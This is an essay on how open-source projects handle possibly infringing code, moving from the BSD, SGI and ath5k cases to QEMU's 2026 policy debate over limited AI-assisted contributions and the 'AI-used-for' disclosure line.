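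Only the copyright holder can forgive infringement that has already happened. Version 3 of the GPL provides for this automatically in some cases, by permanently restoring the licence to a first-time violator who fixes the problem within 30 days of the copyright holder's notice. Version 2 has no such clause. Hosting sites can allow less than 30 days. If a takedown notice covers only part of a repository, GitHub generally gives the repository's owner about one business day to remove that part before it disables the whole repository.

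### Three files out of 18,000

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley distributed their own version of Unix, called BSD. It contained code from AT&T, where Unix originated, so recipients needed an AT&T licence. The Berkeley group gradually replaced that code. Marshall Kirk McKusick, a member of the group, describes in *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* (1999) how volunteers rewrote the standard commands and libraries from published descriptions. Three developers then went through the kernel file by file and removed the AT&T code. Six files were too hard to replace quickly, so the group left them out of Networking Release 2, which it published in June 1991.

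A company called BSDi filled in the six missing files and sold the result. In 1992 Unix System Laboratories (USL), the AT&T subsidiary that owned Unix, sued BSDi, and later the university. In March 1993 a federal judge refused to stop the distribution of BSD. He doubted that USL still had a valid copyright in the relevant version of Unix, because AT&T had distributed copies without the copyright notices that American law then required. The university also had a complaint against USL, whose Unix included Berkeley code without the required credit.

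The parties settled in early 1994, after Novell bought USL. According to McKusick, the university removed three of the release's 18,000 files, made minor changes to others, and added USL copyright notices to about 70, which people could still redistribute freely. USL promised not to sue anyone who built on the cleaned-up version, 4.4BSD-Lite.

Although only three files were removed, the change was difficult for downstream projects. FreeBSD's developers had built their system on Networking Release 2 and had to stop shipping that version by the end of July 1994. They then had to move their work onto 4.4BSD-Lite, which lacked large pieces of a working system, and they did not release the result until November.

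### SGI's memory allocator

SCO's campaign against Linux turned up some Unix-derived code. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2003, the company showed slides comparing Unix source with a Linux memory allocator, a routine that assigns free memory and reclaims it. Photographs of the slides reached the web, and Bruce Perens and other developers soon identified the code. SGI, a computer maker with a Unix licence, had contributed it to support its own large machines.

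By then SGI had already dealt with it. In an open letter that October, SGI vice president Rich Altmaier wrote that the company had compared its Linux contributions with Unix System V after SCO made its first allegations. It found three fragments, totalling at most 200 lines out of more than a million, and released patches on 30 June and 3 July to replace them. He said Linux had never needed the fragments because the kernel already had better routines for the same jobs. A further search found a few more trivial pieces, which SGI was also replacing.

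SCO's claim to the allocator was weak, because the code dated from the 1970s and SCO, then called Caldera, had released early versions of Unix under a BSD-style licence in 2002. Copying it into Linux was still a small mistake, because that licence required a copyright notice, which the Linux copy lacked, and an acknowledgement in advertising, which is incompatible with the GPL. Removing the code did not satisfy SCO, which told SGI that it would terminate the company's Unix licence. SGI replied that SCO had no right to do so, and SCO does not appear to have sued.

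### The ath5k driver

A review let developers keep the code in ath5k, a Linux driver for Atheros wireless chips. Atheros supplied only a compiled version of the layer that controls the radio. Reyk Floeter had worked out how that layer behaved and written an open replacement for it in OpenBSD. Linux developers wanted to adapt his code, but suspicions that he had copied Atheros's held them back until the Software Freedom Law Center (SFLC), which gives free legal help to open-source projects, examined it. In July 2007 the SFLC announced that it had found no infringement.

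In August, a Linux developer posted a patch that replaced the permissive licence notices on several files, including Floeter's, with the GPL. OpenBSD's developers objected that only the files' authors could change the notices, and the patch never reached Torvalds's kernel. The SFLC traced the driver's history, worked out which parts people could distribute under the original permissive licence, and published guidelines on keeping permissive notices in GPL projects. The driver went into Linux 2.6.25 in April 2008.

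### What made these cases manageable

The doubtful code was a tiny part of BSD and Linux, and ath5k was a single driver. Somebody also knew, or could find out, where the code came from. Berkeley and USL both had AT&T's source, and SGI's Unix licence let it make a comparison that volunteers could not. Floeter and the other ath5k authors were still available to answer questions.

Berkeley and SGI also had people who could replace the code. Berkeley had spent years organising rewrites before anyone sued, and SGI's engineers only had to call existing routines.

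A project with AI-assisted code may have capable programmers, but it often won't know how many patches are affected or what the model copied. In *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, Bennée (2026) reports that QEMU has between 5 and 11.5 million lines of code, depending on how one counts, and a Git history going back to 2003. About two-thirds of the code has maintainers with time to look after it. In the remaining third, nobody may understand a function well enough to replace it.

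### QEMU's proposal

QEMU's developers banned AI-assisted code in 2025. On 28 May 2026, Bonzini posted a proposal to relax the ban, *PATCH docs/devel* (Bonzini, 2026). He posted a revised version, *PATCH v2 docs/devel* (Bonzini, 2026), the next day. His explanation drew heavily on an email by Kevin Wolf.

Bonzini accepted that models might still reproduce copyrighted code. He argued that the balance of risk had changed, because projects that took AI-assisted patches had not run into serious legal trouble and organisations such as Red Hat considered the risk acceptable. But he noted that volunteers lack a company's legal backing, and that even an unfounded dispute would distract them for a long time.

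He also disagreed with Red Hat about the remedy. Wright and Fontana had relied largely on human oversight, whereas the proposal called attentiveness and oversight "not a practical way to address this". That is a fair criticism. Bonzini wanted to allow AI only where a copyright violation would be "easy to revert and unlikely to spread":

- Mechanical changes, though contributors should use a deterministic tool if they can.
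- Bug fixes of 20 lines or less, not counting tests.
- Documentation and code comments, with all technical details checked.
- Tests, if the contributor confirms that they check the intended behaviour. A regression test, which guards against the return of an old bug, must also fail without the fix.

Anyone who wanted to send something else had to contact the maintainer first. The revised version added that maintainers could treat such contributions as experiments and did not have to accept them. Core code that other parts of QEMU depend on was off-limits without a maintainer's agreement.

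Bonzini also hoped the limits would protect maintainers from burnout, since AI reduces the effort of writing patches but not of reviewing them.

### The "AI-used-for" line

When a model produced or substantially shaped a patch, the contributor would add an "AI-used-for" line above the sign-off. It lists one or more of "code", "tests", "docs" and "research", with an optional explanation:

```
AI-used-for: tests, docs
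AI-used-for: code (refactoring)
```

Using autocompletion or asking a model to check a patch before submitting it doesn't count. Contributors don't have to include their prompts, but may do so if the prompts would help a reviewer. Bonzini's example of a useful prompt is an instruction to move a named field from one data structure to another. "Write testcases for the new functions" is too vague to be worth including.

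Other projects mostly use "Assisted-by". Bonzini chose different wording partly because it shows that the contributor has read QEMU's policy. It also gives reviewers more information, which is useful because model-generated tests need different scrutiny from model-generated main code. But contributors don't have to name the model.

### Maydell's objection

Peter Maydell, who had defended the simplicity of the old ban, agreed with most of the reasoning but objected to letting individual maintainers make exceptions. He thought a maintainer could reasonably volunteer for more review work if the limits existed only to reduce that work. But if QEMU wanted to limit the "blast-radius" of having to remove a tainted contribution, he thought the same limits should apply to the whole project.

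Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer could judge whether code was so specific to QEMU, and followed so automatically from its purpose, that accidental copying was practically impossible. Bonzini gave two examples. A developer might use a model to update QEMU code while the matching kernel interface was still changing. In that case, a person would have supplied the design. Or a contributor might write the documentation for a Rust macro and have a model generate the routine code around it.

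These answers are about how likely copying is, while Maydell was asking how hard it would be to undo. Both affect the risk, and a maintainer can probably tell when code has no plausible counterpart elsewhere. But if that judgment is enough to accept core code, the project is no longer deciding by how easily the code could be removed. If the maintainer is wrong, the whole project has to clean up.

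Maydell also disliked the exception for documentation. Code at least has to compile and pass tests, he wrote, but only "human eyeballs" check documentation. He thought documentation should record what the developers intended. He did not object to using a model to translate or correct text a person had written. Tsirkin stressed how much this helps non-native speakers.

### What QEMU adopted

QEMU replaced its ban on AI-generated code in December 2026, according to the Russian news report *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 7 December 2026). The new rules allow such code under certain conditions, require the "AI-used-for" line, and make the submitter responsible for the code.

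Large changes are still excluded, as the developers had not reached a consensus on them and postponed the decision. This exclusion seems closer to Maydell's position than the May draft was, since the draft would have let a maintainer agree to large changes case by case. OpenNET describes the permitted contributions as small pieces of code and doesn't mention the 20-line limit, so that number may have changed.

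The adopted rules are stricter about communication. Only people may write to maintainers, open pull requests or report problems, though they may use AI to correct their grammar and quote the results of automated bug-finding tools. Alex Bennée had asked in May for a ban on AI-written commit messages, because explaining a change shows that its author understands it. A person's own explanation could also help whoever has to rewrite the code later.

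### A copied test and a copied core function

Two years ago, a hypothetical calendar library merged two pieces of code that a model had copied from the same GPL program. One was a test for leap years, and the other was the function that calculates recurring dates.

| | Test | Core function |
|---|---|---|
| Lines when merged | 60 | 40 |
| Later commits that changed it | 2 | 14 |
| Functions that call it | 0 | 9 |
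| Code adapted from it | None | A function for weekly events |
| Work needed | Delete the file, write a new test | Rewrite two functions, check nine callers |
| Time | An afternoon | Two or three weeks |

The maintainer removes the test by deleting one file. The library still works, but its leap-year handling is untested until somebody writes a new test from the calendar standard.

The core function is shorter but much harder to remove. Git can't automatically reverse the commit that added it, because 14 later commits changed the same lines. Perhaps only 18 of the original lines survive, but deleting them would not be enough, because other people wrote their additions around the copied structure. The weekly function has the same problem, and a search for the original text may not find it.

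The replacement also has to preserve behaviour that users rely on, such as skipping months without a 31st. The maintainer has read the old function dozens of times, so he is a poor choice to write the new one. Once the replacement is finished, he has to add it to every release he still supports and persuade the display company to update its firmware.

The maintainer can remove the test quickly, but the copyright owner can still claim damages for past infringement. If the library's source releases included the test, the maintainer distributed an infringing copy for two years.

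### Is reversibility a good test?

Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions* says in its summary of the proposal that tests, documentation and mechanical clean-ups are easier to revert than widely used code. This is true of tests and most documentation, but not always of mechanical changes. If a model renames a function in 300 files, the change soon becomes hard to undo because later patches touch many of the same lines. The better reason to allow such a rename is that it contains almost nothing anyone could own.

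Small bug fixes fall in between. Twenty lines can contain a protected function, as rangeCheck showed. Reverting a fix also brings back the bug, so the maintainer needs to have a replacement ready, and needs it urgently if the bug affects security. But someone who understands the bug can usually write another short fix in a day.

QEMU's proposal relies most on reversibility when it allows AI-generated tests. A test is often a whole new file, where a model has little context and may be more likely to copy. The proposal accepts that risk because a copied test is easy to remove. This seems sensible, and GCC makes a similar exception.

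The test works less well over time. A small fix that is easy to revert this month may become the basis for something larger next year, and nobody will reconsider whether it should have been allowed. A project could reduce this problem by scanning new AI-assisted patches shortly before each release, while they are still easy to remove.

### Finding every patch from one model

If researchers found that a particular model had copied heavily from GPL programs, a project might want to check everything that model wrote. Under the older kernel format, a developer could search the commit messages for the model's name. If the model had contributed to 2,000 patches and authors had disclosed this in a quarter of them, the search would find at most 500. It would find fewer if maintainers had removed the disclosure line from some patches before applying them.

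QEMU's line doesn't require the model's name, so the same search is impossible. A developer could list every patch marked "AI-used-for: code" and ask each author which model they had used, but some would have forgotten or left the project. The line does separate code from tests, documentation and research, so the developer could start with the patches that would be hardest to remove. Contributors could also add the model's name to the optional explanation with almost no effort.

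Even with complete records, a search for all code written with a particular model would return mostly code that was not copied. If the project knows which program the model copied from, it can compare its own source with that program directly. This also finds copies that contributors never disclosed and copies made by other models or by people. Disclosure lines are more useful when nobody yet knows what the model copied, because they help the project decide where to look first.

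### When the code is in thousands of commits

If contributors kept disclosing AI use at the rate they did for Linux 7.3, ten releases, or about two years of work, would contain nearly 19,000 changesets marked as AI-assisted. If removing or rewriting each one took four hours, the job would take one person about 40 years. If one in a hundred contained copied code, the developers would needlessly replace nearly 18,700 harmless changes and probably introduce new bugs.

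The law is unlikely to require this. An owner would normally have to base her claim on particular functions. The project can remove those functions and search for other code from the same program. If the owner refuses to show her code, as SCO did, the project can do little useful removal.

The more realistic danger is that a project will keep facing small, valid claims from different owners. BSD's developers could protect everyone who used the cleaned-up release by making one agreement with USL. A project whose patches contain functions from 50 programs with different owners would have to reach an agreement with each owner or remove that owner's code.

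Coding agents could make those removals much easier. An agent can draft a replacement, update the callers and run the tests in a few hours. It might copy the same function again, but by this stage the developers know exactly which text to avoid, so they can compare the replacement with the original before merging it. Someone still has to review the result and understand what the old function did, which will be hardest in the parts of a project that nobody actively maintains.
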